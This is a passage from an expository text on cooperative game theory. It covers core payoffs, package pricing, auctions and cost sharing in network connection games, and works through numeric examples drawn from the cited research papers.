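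They also point out that the core excludes payments to third parties. Suppose, in the one-house example, A pays B 1 to stay away and then buys the house for 5. The seller and B then have 2 between them, but they could have 3 by trading with each other.

No prices can stabilise an assignment that falls short of the largest total gain. A market in which people arrive one at a time may end up with such an assignment, because it may have to match some people before others appear. Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and Grandi (2025), in *Stability in Online Assignment Games*, measure an assignment's instability by the most that any group could gain by trading among themselves instead. In the table, if buyer 1 gets house 1 and buyer 2 gets house 2, the total gain is 14. With the best choice of prices, the instability is 2, the difference between 14 and the largest possible total, 16. If each pair instead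 splits its gain equally, the instability is 2.5, because the owners of houses 1 and 2 could trade with buyers 2 and 3, and the four together would gain 2.5 more.

### When a price per item is not enough

If buyers want more than one item, the core can contain payoffs that no single price per item can produce. Suppose a seller has two identical chairs that are worth nothing to her. The only buyer values one chair at 10 and a second at 4. Their total gain is 14, and every division of it is in the core. But the buyer will take the second chair only if each chair costs 4 or less, so the seller gets at most 8 in a competitive equilibrium. To get 12, she would have to charge 12 for the pair and, say, 10 for a single chair.

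Robles and Núñez (2014) prove in *One-seller assignment markets with multi-unit demands* that competitive equilibria in these markets correspond exactly to outcomes that are stable against deviations by pairs. The core is never empty, but the core payoffs that are best for the buyers or for the seller are equilibrium payoffs only under further conditions.

There may also be no competitive equilibrium. Suppose a seller has two loudspeakers that are worth nothing to her. Paula values the pair at 3 but has no use for a single speaker. Sam values either speaker at 2 and has no use for a second. A competitive equilibrium must produce the largest gain, which is 3 and requires Paula to get both speakers. If either speaker costs less than 2, Sam wants to buy one. If both cost at least 2, the pair costs at least 4 and Paula does not want it. Therefore, no competitive equilibrium exists.

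A separate price for the pair does not help if everyone faces the same prices. Suppose the pair costs 2.5 and a single speaker costs 2. Paula now wants the pair and Sam wants nothing, but the seller would rather sell the speakers separately for a total of 4. She assumes she can find a buyer for each at the posted price, although only Sam would pay 2 for one. Any single-speaker price that keeps Sam from buying causes the same problem.

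Setting different package prices for different buyers solves the problem. Paula can have the pair for 2.5 or a single speaker for nothing, and Sam can have one speaker or both for 2. The seller's best alternative to selling Paula the pair is to give her one speaker and sell Sam the other for 2, so the seller prefers to sell Paula the pair. Paula's price for the pair can be anything from 2 to 3. The seller's payoff in the core has the same range, and it is at least 2 because the seller and Sam could gain 2 without Paula.

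Milgrom (2007), in *Package Auctions and Exchanges*, writes that when some goods are not substitutes, there is typically no competitive equilibrium, but the core is not empty. With a single seller, the core always contains the division that gives her the whole gain from trade, since no group can trade without her.

If the two speakers have different owners, however, the core can be empty. Paula can pay the two owners at most 3 in total, so one of them gets no more than 1.5. Sam can offer that owner more, since he values her speaker at 2. But if Sam buys a speaker, the other owner sells nothing. She can then undercut Sam's supplier, or join Paula in offering the supplier a better deal. Because the core is empty, no prices can make any of these outcomes stable.

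### Five ways to set prices

*The Package Assignment Model* (Bikhchandani and Ostroy, 2002) connected package prices with linear programming and the core. In its model, a clearinghouse collects packages from sellers and passes them to buyers. The model has four versions, which differ in what the clearinghouse may do to the packages and how prices may vary. *Core and pricing equilibria in combinatorial exchanges* (Bichler and Waldherr, 2017) added a fifth.

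| Setting | What the clearinghouse may do | What a price may depend on | Can prices support selling both speakers to Paula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Open packages and repack the items | The items only | No |
| Second | Change the names of buyer and seller on sealed packages | The package | No |
| Third | Change the seller's name only | The package and the buyer | Yes |
| Fourth | Pass packages on unchanged | The package, the buyer and the seller | Yes |
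| Fifth | Open packages and repack the items | Each participant's whole bundle and who she is | Yes |

The restrictions on handling packages matter because different prices invite resale. In the speaker example, Paula could take a single speaker for nothing and sell it to Sam. The personal prices work only if the rules prevent this. They also require a great deal of information. Ten different items can form 1,023 packages, and each buyer may need her own price for every one of them. (Lindahl prices for public goods are personal too, but there everyone shares the same good.)

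With one seller, the equilibria with personal package prices make up the whole core, as they do for the speakers. With several sellers, Bikhchandani and Ostroy's equilibria are still in the core but may not include all of it. Bichler and Waldherr show that the equilibria in their fifth setting coincide with the core whenever the core is not empty.

Markets with the same coalition values can differ in how much of the core their competitive outcomes cover. A market game is a set of coalition values that could come from an exchange economy with money. Shapley and Shubik (1975), in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games*, prove that any market game can come from a market whose competitive outcomes fill the core. For any payoff in the core, the same game can also come from a market where that payoff is the only competitive outcome.

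### Payments outside the market

Grosz and Vanoli (2026), in *Stability in Combinatorial Markets with Side Payments*, study what changes in these five settings if participants can also pay each other directly. They call an outcome stable if no coalition can trade under the same pricing rules and make every member better off. A stable outcome need not be a competitive equilibrium. For example, if Paula pays 1.5 for each speaker, the outcome is stable in their sense, because the seller would not give up 3 to sell to Sam for at most 2. But it is not a competitive equilibrium, because Sam wants a speaker at 1.5.

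In one of their examples, a seller can supply either one or two units for a total cost of 10. One buyer values a unit at 9 and another values a unit at 4. If both must pay the same price, it has to be at least 5 to cover the cost, which is too much for the second buyer. The first cannot cover the cost alone, so they do not trade, even though they could gain 3 in total. If the first buyer can pay the second 1, both can buy at a price of 5. Personal prices of 6 and 4 have the same effect without a side payment.

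Grosz and Vanoli prove that this substitution works in general:

- If buyers can pay other buyers and sellers can pay other sellers, all five settings have the same stable payoffs. These are the payoffs in the ordinary core, where anyone can pay anyone.
- In the fourth and fifth settings, the stable payoffs are the same with or without side payments.
- In the third setting, where prices depend on the buyer but not the seller, the same payoffs are stable if sellers can pay each other.

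For the fourth setting, the proof takes each side payment in turn and tries to replace it with changes to the prices of actual trades. In the example, the first buyer pays the seller 1 more and the second pays her 1 less. If the whole payment can't be made through a chain of trades, the payer could keep some of the money and share it with the people connected to her through trade, making them all better off, so the original outcome was not stable.

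In the first two settings, side payments can also destroy stability. In another of their examples, simplified here, two sellers each own a desk and a lamp. One seller values her desk at 3 and the other values hers at 6, and both value their lamps at 3. Parting with both items would cost either seller 20. One buyer will pay 10 for two desks but has no use for only one, and another will pay 5 for a lamp.

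If all desks sell at one price and side payments are not allowed, that price must be at least 6, so the desk buyer does not buy. Competition between the sellers keeps the price of a lamp at 3, and this outcome is stable, with a gain of 2 for the lamp buyer. If the sellers can pay each other, they can sell both desks for 10 and share a gain of 1 with the desk buyer, which is better for them than selling a lamp for no gain. The lamp buyer can then win back either seller, because their trade produces a gain of 2. But competition between the sellers then lowers the price of a lamp to 3 again, which makes selling the desks more attractive, so no outcome is stable. Personal prices have the same effect, because they let the desk buyer pay the two sellers different amounts.

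### Many copies of the same traders

In the chair example, the seller can get up to 14 in the core but at most 8 in a competitive equilibrium. This difference disappears if there are two identical sellers and two identical buyers.

The total gain is now 28, and any seller and buyer could gain 14 together. Every such pair must therefore get exactly 14, so both sellers have the same payoff, s, and both buyers have the payoff 14 − s. But one seller could sell one chair to each buyer without the other seller. Since each buyer values a first chair at 10, these three people would gain 20. To prevent this, s + 2(14 − s) must be at least 20, so s can be at most 8. Each seller's payoff now ranges from zero to 8 in both the core and the competitive equilibria.

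The core usually shrinks to the competitive equilibria more slowly than this, but the mechanism is general. As the market grows, people can form more groups that exclude anyone who receives too much. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Edgeworth in 1881. In 1963, Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that the core converges to the set of competitive equilibria as an economy adds identical copies of its original traders. Their assumptions include that people always want more, prefer mixtures of goods to extremes, and start with some of every good. A year later, Robert Aumann showed, without the assumption about mixtures, that the two sets are equal if there is a continuum of traders, each too small to matter individually.

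The theorem fails if people can have enough and cannot trade for money. Braverman and colleagues give an example from Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser that can be described using office desks. Three people share one window desk and two ordinary desks, and each needs a desk for exactly one week. A week at the window is worth 2 to the first two people and nothing to the third, while a week at an ordinary desk is worth 1 to everyone. Each starts with the right to use the window desk for a third of the week and an ordinary desk for the rest.

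If window time costs no more than ordinary time, the first two people each want the window desk for the whole week. If it costs more, they can afford only the third of a week each that they started with, and the third person's share goes unsold because she does not want it. There is therefore no competitive equilibrium. But if the first two split the window desk equally and the third takes an ordinary desk, no group can make all its members better off. Braverman and colleagues restore equilibrium by using several currencies and redistributing spending power that people do not need. They prove that a stricter version of the core shrinks to the resulting equilibria.

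Where its assumptions hold, the limit theorem supports price-taking. Even if people can bargain in any groups they like, the only outcomes that survive in a large market are close to those that price-takers would reach. But the theorem assumes that everyone's preferences are known, so it does not show that a single buyer would reveal hers.

### Understating demand in a small market

Suppose the seller with two chairs faces the original buyer, who values a first chair at 10 and a second at 4, and a newcomer who values one chair at 3. An auctioneer asks how many chairs each buyer wants at each price and sets the lowest price that clears the market. If both buyers answer honestly, the price is 3 per chair and the original buyer gets both chairs, for a payoff of 14 − 6 = 8.

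If she took the price as fixed, she would keep the second chair, because it is worth 4 to her and giving it up would save only 3. But if she says she wants only one chair, the newcomer can have the other, and the price falls to zero. She then also saves 3 on the first chair, which she would overlook as a price-taker. Her payoff rises to 10, while the total gain falls from 14 to 13.

With four chairs and two buyers of each kind, understating demand no longer helps. If one of the larger buyers asks for only one chair, one newcomer gets a chair, but the other still wants one at any price below 3. The price therefore stays at 3, and the buyer who understated her demand loses 1.

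In the one-house example, charging A her pivot payment removes the problem even though the market is small. That payment is 7, the lowest competitive price, and it depends on B's value, not on A's. An auction that charges every winner her pivot payment is a Vickrey auction.

Milgrom notes that Vickrey auctions for packages can produce payoffs outside the core. Suppose Tess joins the market for speakers and, like Sam, values either one at 2. Sam and Tess should now get one each, for a total gain of 4. Without Tess, the others could gain 3 by giving Paula the pair. With Tess, they gain only the 2 that Sam's speaker is worth to him, so Tess pays the difference of 1. Sam pays 1 for the same reason. The seller gets 2, but Paula would pay up to 3 for the pair, so the seller and Paula can block this outcome.

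To stay in the core, Sam and Tess must pay at least 3 between them. But if they pay 1.5 each when both are honest, either may be able to pay less by understating their value, which leaves the other to cover more of the 3. Csáji and Csercsik (2026), in *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks*, find the same conflict in auctions for gas pipeline capacity. Pivot payments are in the core if all consumers can get gas from every source on the same terms and do not care which source they use. If access differs between consumers, pivot payments can fall outside the core. Csáji and Csercsik propose prices based on the dual of the allocation problem. These always give core payoffs, but bidders may gain by misstating what the gas is worth to them.

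## Cost sharing when each participant pays for particular resources

Suppose Ada and Ben each need a road from their farm to a town. A direct road from either farm costs 7. They could instead each build a side road to a junction for 2 and share a road from the junction to the town for 6. The shared network costs 10, while two direct roads would cost 14. In the core, neither pays more than 7, so Ada pays between 3 and 7 and Ben pays the rest of the 10.

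These conditions cover only the totals. In *Near-Optimal Network Design with Selfish Agents*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2008) study what happens if people choose which links in a network, such as roads, to pay for. In their connection game, each participant pledges an amount to each link, and the pledges buy the link if they cover its cost. Anyone can use a bought link, including people who pledged nothing to it. Each participant wants to pay as little as possible, but would pay any amount to connect the points she needs connected. The same rules can apply to machines, warehouses or other resources, as long as each participant knows which sets of them would meet her needs.

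The reaction assumption, as in Nash equilibrium, is that everyone else's pledges stay the same. If Ada chooses another route, she can therefore still use everything Ben is paying for.

### What stable pledges require

The residual cost of a resource to Ada is the part of its cost that other people's pledges do not cover. If resource j costs c_j, her residual cost q_j is c_j minus the others' pledges to j, or zero if they already cover it. She can obtain any set of resources by paying their residual costs. Her pledges are therefore unilaterally stable when, for every set S that meets her needs,

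her total pledges ≤ the sum of q_j over the resources j in S.

If this holds for everyone, the pledges have three properties:

- The pledges to each resource add up either to exactly its cost or to zero. Otherwise, someone could withdraw money without losing anything.
- Nobody pays for a resource she could do without. A bought network therefore contains no loops, because anyone paying for a link in a loop could stop and still be connected by the other links.
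- Nobody pays more than the residual cost of her cheapest alternative.

Suppose Ada and Ben each pay 5. If each puts 2 into their own side road and 3 into the shared road, the pledges are stable, because each one's alternative costs 7. Suppose instead that Ada puts all 5 into the shared road, while Ben pays the remaining 1 for it and 2 for each side road. Each still pays 5 in total, so the payments are still in the core, but Ben would withdraw the 2 he pledged to Ada's side road because he does not use it.

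The core's condition for a single person uses full cost instead of residual cost, so Ada must pay no more than she would if nobody else contributed anything. Since residual cost is never higher than full cost, stable pledges always satisfy this condition, but payments that satisfy it may not result from any stable pledges.

Anshelevich and colleagues give an example with four towns at the corners of a square, where a road along any side costs 1. Ada wants to connect two opposite corners, and Ben wants to connect the other two. Acting alone, each would need roads along two sides, at a cost of 2, but roads along three sides are enough for both, at a total cost of 3. The core therefore contains every division of this total in which each pays between 1 and 2.

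If they build three sides, Ada uses one end road and the middle road, and Ben uses the middle road and the other end road. Each must pay 1 for their own end road, because the other has no use for it. But neither will pay anything for the middle road, because Ada could instead build the missing fourth side for 1 and complete her route along Ben's end road, and Ben could do the same with Ada's. The same is true of any three sides, so this game has no stable pledges. The core is calculated as if Ada's other route would cost 2, but it costs her only 1 when Ben's road is already there.

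### Stable pledges outside the core

The pledge test is stricter about deviations by individuals, but it doesn't cover deviations by groups. Suppose n people all need to connect the same two points, and they can buy either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs n. If each pays 1 for the expensive link, nobody can gain alone, because withdrawing the money would break the connection and buying the cheap link would also cost 1. But together they could buy the cheap link for 1/n each. Any two of them could also block the arrangement by buying the cheap link for 0.5 each.

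No other division of the expensive link's cost is stable, because anyone paying more than 1 would buy the cheap link herself. Any non-negative payments for the cheap link that add up to 1 are stable and in the core. The participants might end up with either link, since the test does not cover how they choose.

The price of anarchy is the cost of the most expensive stable arrangement divided by the lowest cost at which everyone's needs could be met. In this example it is n, and it can never be higher in a connection game. If the total were more than n times the lowest cost, someone would be paying more than the lowest cost, and she could save money by buying the cheapest network for everyone. (Strong equilibrium, which also tests changes by groups, would reject the expensive link.)

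### Core payments without stable pledges

The square shows that a core can exist without stable pledges. *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (Hoefer, 2010) gives another example, in which people pay to cut connections instead of building them. Suppose pipes from three water tanks, X, Y and Z, meet at a junction. It costs 2 to close pipe X, 2 to close pipe Y and 3 to close pipe Z. Ada wants to stop water from flowing between X and Y, so she needs pipe X or pipe Y closed. Ben wants to separate Z from both other tanks, so he needs either pipe Z closed or both of the others.

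Alone, Ada would pay 2 and Ben would pay 3. The cheapest solution for both is to close X and Y for 4, since closing Z and one other pipe would cost 5. The core requires that Ada pay at most 2, Ben pay at most 3, and together they pay 4, so Ada pays at least 1 and Ben pays at least 2.

But suppose they close X and Y, with Ada contributing something. If she contributes to both pipes, she can withdraw one of her pledges, because the other pipe stays closed and that is all she needs. If she contributes to only one, Ben is paying for the other in full, and she can withdraw everything. Stable pledges would therefore require Ben to pay the whole 4, but he could close Z for 3. (Hoefer's proof names pipe X at this point, apparently a misprint.)

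The other ways of meeting both needs fail too.

| Closed pipes | Total cost | Why no pledges are stable |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 4 | Ada would withdraw any money she pledged, and Ben would rather pay 3 for Z than 4 for both |
| Z and either X or Y | 5 | Ada must pay 2 and Ben must pay 3 for Z, but he could close the remaining pipe for 2 |
| All three | 7 | Ben must pay for Z and so needs neither of the others, which leaves Ada paying for two pipes when she needs one |

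If Ada and Ben took turns adjusting their pledges, they could repeat the same changes indefinitely. After Ben switches to Z, Ada has to close X or Y herself. Ben then saves 1 by closing the other of those two instead of Z, which lets Ada withdraw her money again.

### When everyone needs the same destination

Stable pledges always exist if each participant wants to connect one point of her own to a shared destination, like the town in the first example. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that some stable pledges then pay for a cheapest possible network. The price of stability, which is the cost of the cheapest stable arrangement divided by the lowest possible cost, is therefore 1.

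Splitting the cost of each link equally among its users would not always work, because someone might have a cheaper route. The proof instead gives a procedure for finding suitable pledges:

1. Take a cheapest network. It has no loops, so each person has one route to the destination. Start with the links farthest from the destination and work inwards.
2. At each link, ask the people who depend on it to pay, one after another, until they have covered its cost. Nobody has to pay so much that her total would exceed the cost of her cheapest route without that link. Work out the cost of that route by counting links outside the network at full cost, links she has already helped to pay for at the amount she pledged, and the network's other links as free.
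3. If the pledges cover every link, they are stable, because nobody has a cheaper alternative.
4. If they do not cover some link, everyone who depends on it has another route that would cost her no more than she is already paying. Some of these people can switch to their other routes and bring everyone else with them, so that nobody needs the link any more. Nobody pays more than before, but their money now covers a complete network, whereas previously it fell short. The new network is therefore cheaper than the original, which is impossible because the original was a cheapest network.

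Choosing who switches in the last step is difficult because an alternative route may follow some of the old network before leaving it, and people farther out may depend on those links. In the proof, the people who switch are those whose alternative routes leave the old network closest to the unpaid link. Each of them then keeps a whole branch connected, including everyone farther out on it.

In the first example, Ada and Ben each pay 2 for their side roads. Since a direct road would cost 7, each is willing to pay up to 5 for the shared road, and the combined 10 covers its cost of 6. If the shared road cost 11, 10 would not be enough. But the network would then cost 15, more than the 14 for two direct roads, so it would not be the cheapest.

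The theorem does not rule out more expensive stable arrangements. Ada and Ben might build Ada's direct road and both side roads for 11, with Ben travelling through the junction and past Ada's farm. If Ada pays 5 towards her direct road, and Ben pays the other 2 and the full cost of both side roads, neither can gain alone. Ben pays 6 in total, which is less than the 7 his direct road would cost. Ada could use the side road that Ben has paid for, but she would then have to pay 6 instead of 5, for the road from the junction to the town.

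Even when stable pledges pay for a cheapest network, they may be outside the core. Hoefer points out that the core can be empty in games with a common destination. For example, suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each have a farm, and there is a junction between each pair of farms. Each farm can have a road to either of its two junctions, and each junction can have a road to the town. Each of the nine possible roads costs 1.

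Any two of the farms can share the junction between them for a total of 3, but connecting all three costs 5. In the core, no pair could pay more than 3, so all three could pay at most 4.5. The core is therefore empty. Yet the following pledges are stable:

- Ada pays 1 for a road to the junction she shares with Ben.
- Ben pays 1 for his road to that junction and 1 for its road to the town.
- Cleo pays 1 for a road to the junction she shares with Ada and 1 for its road to the town.

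Ada cannot leave her farm for less than 1, and every other route open to Ben or Cleo costs at least 2. But Ben and Cleo pay 4 in total and could share the junction between their farms for 3.

The common-destination theorem also holds if each person has a maximum they would pay to be connected. It therefore covers the earlier all-or-nothing project that costs 12, which can be treated as a single link that Ada, Ben and Cleo all want.

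People who adjust their pledges one at a time may never reach a stable arrangement. In another of Anshelevich and colleagues' examples, three people each begin with a separate route to the destination that costs 4. Each can instead pay 3 for a shortcut to the middle of a neighbour's route and travel the rest of the way for free. After one person does this, the neighbour takes a shortcut to the third person's route and stops paying for her own. The first person loses her connection and returns to her original route. The situation is now the same as after the first move, but with the roles changed, so the process can continue forever.

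The proof's procedure also starts from a cheapest network, which can be very hard to find when the network is large. Given a reasonably cheap network instead, a fast algorithm can find one that costs no more, with pledges that are almost stable. The algorithm can make the largest percentage that any one person could save by changing their pledges as small as desired, but smaller percentages take longer to reach.

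### When people need different connections

When participants have no common destination, the cheapest stable network may cost more than the cheapest network overall. An example from Anshelevich and colleagues can be drawn as a square whose sides cost 3, 5, 3 and 5 in order, with one diagonal that costs 6. Ben wants to connect the corners the diagonal joins, and Ada wants to connect the other two.

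The cheapest network consists of both short sides and one long side, and costs 11. Each person must pay 3 for the short side that only they use. Neither will contribute more than 2 to the long side, because they could instead pay 5 for the other long side and use the other person's short side for free. Together they will pay at most 10, which is less than the network costs. But they can agree on a network of the short sides and the diagonal, which costs 12. Ada pays for both short sides and 1 of the 6 for the diagonal, and Ben pays the other 5. The price of stability is therefore 12/11. In this game, people also have to split the cost of at least one link, because no pledges are stable if each link is paid for by only one person.

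The difference can be much larger. Suppose the sides of the earlier square cost almost nothing, and Ada and Ben again want to connect opposite corners. Another n − 2 people need to travel between two distant points. They can use a direct link that costs 1 or a detour that costs n − 2 and runs along two sides of the square. If they choose the direct link, they have no reason to pay for the square, and Ada and Ben cannot agree on how to pay for it. If each of the n − 2 people pays 1 for the detour, either Ada or Ben is already connected and the other needs only one more side. Every stable arrangement includes the detour, so with 12 people the cheapest stable arrangement costs about 10, although a network costing just over 1 would meet everyone's needs.

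Anshelevich and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a network has any stable pledges is NP-complete, so a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. Each variable becomes a person who chooses between two routes, one for true and one for false. Each clause, a condition that the variables must meet, becomes a pair of people with the same conflict as Ada and Ben in the square. The pair can agree only if one of the chosen routes provides a link they can both use. Stable pledges therefore exist exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses.

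Part of the difficulty is that people who change route can use other people's links for free. If they had to pay the full cost of every new link, Ada and Ben could each pay 1.5 in the square where every side costs 1, because their alternatives would then cost 2. Even this stricter rule would not be enough in every network. Harks, Huber and Surek (2017), in *A Characterization of Undirected Graphs Admitting Optimal Cost Shares*, give a two-person example where the cheapest network costs 22, but one person will pay at most 9 and the other at most 12, leaving 1 unpaid.

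### Almost stable pledges

Exactly stable pledges may not exist, but Anshelevich and colleagues prove that there are always 3-approximate pledges that pay for a cheapest network. Under these pledges, nobody could reduce her payment to less than a third of its current amount. Someone who pays 9 might be able to pay only 3 instead, but not 2. People could therefore still have strong reasons to deviate, unless changing their pledges had other drawbacks.

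The proof divides each person's payment into at most three parts. She could not replace any one part with something cheaper, even if other people paid for the rest of the network. Suppose she withdraws her whole payment and reconnects herself at a cost of D. The same purchase would reconnect her if she withdrew only one part, so each part is at most D and her whole payment is at most 3D.

In the square where every side costs 1, the obvious division is for Ada and Ben to pay 1 each for their own end roads and 0.5 each for the middle road. Either could then switch routes and pay 1 instead of 1.5, so the factor is 1.5. They can reduce it to 1.2 by helping to pay for each other's end roads. Suppose Ada pays 0.75 for her own end road, 0.5 for the middle road and 0.25 for Ben's end road, and Ben does the same in reverse. Ada still pays 1.5 in total, but the least she could now pay by changing her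 payments is 1.25. She could keep her current route and stop paying for Ben's end road, or she could pay 1 for the missing side and keep paying 0.25 for Ben's end road. No other division of the cost of three sides gives a factor below 1.2.

In some larger networks, any pledges that pay for the cheapest network have a factor close to 1.5 or higher. Anshelevich and colleagues' results therefore show that the best factor that can be guaranteed for every network is between 1.5 and 3.

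### Needs that make agreement easier

*Non-cooperative Tree Creation* (Hoefer, 2007) extends the common-destination theorem to games in which people's needs overlap enough to link everyone together. For instance, Ada might need to connect W to X, Ben X to Y, and Cleo Y to Z. If each person has two points to connect, some stable pledges pay for a cheapest network. If people have more points to connect, there are always 2-approximate pledges for such a network. Even with a common destination, exactly stable pledges may not exist if some people have to connect two other points to it. Deciding whether they exist is then NP-complete again, and the price of stability can be at least n − 2.

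In *Exact and Approximate Equilibria for Optimal Group Network Formation*, Anshelevich and Caskurlu consider participants who need to belong to a suitable group but do not mind who is in it. For example, the owner of a server might want connections to at least three other servers for backup. If every point in the network belongs to a participant, there are stable pledges that pay for a cheapest network. If some points belong to nobody, there are always 2-approximate pledges that do so.

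In the proof, two people with the same needs replace each participant at her location. With this change, exactly stable pledges exist. If one person then makes both payments, each is at most the cost of her best alternative, so she pays at most twice that cost in total.

Hoefer and Krysta show in *Geometric Network Design with Selfish Agents* that if costs equal distances on a flat surface, two people who each want to connect two points can always pay for a cheapest network with stable pledges. The square with sides of 1 has no stable pledges because it has no diagonal roads. If each diagonal were available for about 1.41, Ada and Ben could each buy their own. The two diagonals together would cost less than three sides, and neither person would gain by switching to the sides.

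A more general condition concerns how people can substitute one resource for another. In *Resource Buying Games*, Harks and Peis (2012) allow the cost of a resource to depend on how many people use it. They prove that stable pledges always exist if each additional user raises the cost by at least as much as the previous one. If each additional user raises it by no more than the previous one, as with a fixed cost, the guarantee depends on people's needs forming a matroid. In a matroid, a person can move from one sufficient set of resources to another by exchanging one resource at a time, without ever lacking what they need, as someone who needs any two of five machines can.

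Neither the square nor the pipes have this structure. In the square, Ada can travel along one pair of sides or the other, but replacing a single side breaks her route. With the pipes, Ben can close either Z or both X and Y, so one of his options requires more resources than the other.

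## Cost sharing when groups can change their payments together

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each need a year's licence for the same software. A licence covering any two named people costs 4, and one covering all three costs 7. If each pledges 7/3 to the three-person licence, the pledges are unilaterally stable, because anyone who switched alone would have to pay 4 for a two-person licence. But Ada and Ben are paying 14/3 between them, and they would pay only 4 if they switched to a two-person licence together.

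In a strong equilibrium, no coalition can change its members' strategies so that all of them gain while everyone else plays as before. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1959 and restated the definition in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960). In the pledge model, a coalition can move its members' money to any resources it likes, and it expects outsiders to leave their money where it is. Since one person counts as a coalition, every strong equilibrium is unilaterally stable.

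The table shows how the tests differ for the licences.

| Price for all three | Pledges | Unilaterally stable? | In the core? | Strong equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Each pays 7/3 for the three-person licence | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | Each pays 2 for the three-person licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Ada pays 3, Ben 2 and Cleo 1 for the three-person licence | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | Ada pays 4 for a licence with Ben, and Cleo pays 4 for another licence with Ben | Yes | No | No |

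In the core, no pair can pay more than 4 together, so all three can pay at most 6 together. The core is therefore empty when the three-person licence costs 7. When it costs 6, the only payments in the core are 2 each. This split is also a strong equilibrium, because each pair already pays 4 and all three together have no cheaper option.

### From strong equilibrium to the core

Hoefer proves several results that hold for any resources, as long as buying more of them never leaves a participant's needs unmet.

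If a coalition can reduce its members' total payment, some coalition can reduce the payment of every one of its members. Suppose Ada pays 3 and Ben pays 1, and they find a way to meet their needs for 3.2. That is 20% less than their current total of 4, so Ada can pay 2.4 and Ben 0.8. Anyone in the coalition who already pays nothing can drop out and continue to pay nothing. It is therefore enough to check whether any coalition can lower its total payment.

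In every strong equilibrium, then, the participants pay for a cheapest solution. If they were paying for a more expensive one, the contributors could switch to a cheapest solution and all reduce their payments by the same percentage. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 for strong equilibria, whereas it can be as high as the number of participants when only individuals deviate.

The total payments in a strong equilibrium are also in the core. Suppose the members of a coalition S withdraw all their pledges and buy the cheapest set of resources that would serve them on their own. These resources cost c(S) in full, but the coalition pays only their residual cost. In a strong equilibrium, this change would not save the coalition any money, so its members together currently pay no more than the residual cost, which is at most c(S).

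This explains why there is no strong equilibrium when the three-person licence costs 7. But payments in the core may not result from any strong equilibrium, because the core conditions use full costs instead of residual costs. The square and the water pipes in the previous section are examples.

### Buying fractions

Suppose the seller also offered licences for part of the year at a proportional price. Ada, Ben and Cleo could then buy all three two-person licences for half a year each, at 2 per licence. Each person would be named on two of them, so everyone would be covered for the whole year for a total of 6. This saves 1 if the three-person licence costs 7, but nothing if it costs 6.

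Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi prove in *Optimization Games on Graphs* that, for a broad class of games, the core is non-empty exactly when a related linear program has an optimal solution in whole numbers. For games like this one, that means buying fractions of what is on sale would not reduce the total cost. Let x_S be the fraction bought of a set S, where a set is anything on sale that serves a particular group of people. The linear program minimises the sum of c(S)x_S, with every x_S at least zero and the fractions of the sets serving each person adding up to at least 1.

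The dual problem assigns a payment γ_i to each person i. It asks how much money the participants could pay in total if no payment were negative and the people served by any set paid no more than that set costs:

maximise the sum of all γ_i, subject to the sum of γ_i over the people in S being at most c(S) for every set S on sale.

The argument linking the dual to the core has two halves:

- If payments are in the core, the people served by any set pay at most its price, since they could buy it themselves. The payments therefore satisfy the dual's constraints. They also add up to the cost of the cheapest whole-number solution. By the duality theorem, no fractional solution can cost less than this.
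- If buying fractions saves nothing, the best dual payments add up to the cost of the cheapest whole-number solution. Any coalition that left would have to buy sets that between them served all its members. Each of those sets costs at least as much as the people it serves are paying now, so the coalition would not save money.

When the core is nonempty, it is therefore the set of optimal solutions to the dual. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (2026) extends this result to some games with nonlinear costs or gains.

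The half-year licences resemble the half-time timetable for the three hospitals, but the two tests differ in the number of variables they need. The Bondareva–Shapley test has one for every coalition, which for 50 people means more than a quadrillion, while the covering program has only one for each set on sale. *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (2023) argues that the Bondareva–Shapley theorem is less useful than it first appears, both because there are so many coalitions and because its linear program does not use the structure of the underlying problem.

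Suppose friends want to cross a lake in boats that hold any four of them and cost 1 each. Eight friends need two boats, and the core contains equal payments of 1/4. Six friends also need two boats, but if they could hire fractions of a boat, they would need only one and a half, so the core is empty. If each paid 1/3, for example, any four could save money by taking their own boat. *Prime Partitions of Matroids and Matroid Covering Games* (2026) proves that whenever the groups that can share a boat form a matroid, the core is non-empty exactly when the minimum number of boats, with fractions allowed, is an integer.

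### From dual payments to pledges

The dual gives each person's total payment, but a strong equilibrium also has to specify which sets the money goes to. Hoefer takes a cheapest solution and has each person i pledge γ_i to every bought set that serves her.

The people served by a set never pay more than its price, so these pledges cannot exceed the total cost of the bought sets. They cannot fall short of it either, because the γ_i add up to the total cost and everyone is served at least once. Each bought set is therefore paid for exactly, and anyone served by more than one bought set has a γ_i of zero.

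Now suppose a coalition considers buying a different collection of sets while outsiders keep their pledges fixed.

1. If a set is already part of the solution, outsiders have paid their share of it. Its residual cost is the sum of γ_i for the coalition members it serves.
2. If a set is not part of the solution, the coalition must pay its full price, which is at least the sum of γ_i for everyone it serves, including the coalition members among them.
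3. The collection must serve every member of the coalition. It therefore costs at least the sum of γ_i over all the members, which is what they already pay.

No coalition can save money, so the pledges are a strong equilibrium. In these covering games, a strong equilibrium exists exactly when the core is non-empty. The argument works because outsiders' money reduces the price of a bought set only by their own γ_i, so the coalition must still pay for its own members.

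The same is true of facility location games, in which people pay both to open facilities and to connect to them. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo need water from one of two possible wells.

| | Digging the well | Ada's pipe | Ben's pipe | Cleo's pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North well | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| South well | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The cheapest solution is to dig the north well and lay all three pipes, for a total of 12. Payments of 5 by Ada, 2 by Ben and 5 by Cleo are in the core. These payments become pledges when each person pays for their own pipe and puts the rest towards the well. Ada contributes 4 to the well, and Ben and Cleo contribute 1 each.

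Cleo would save 3 on her pipe by switching to the south well, but she would spend 6 in total if she paid for the well alone. She and Ben could switch together for 8, but they now pay only 7. No other coalition can save money either.

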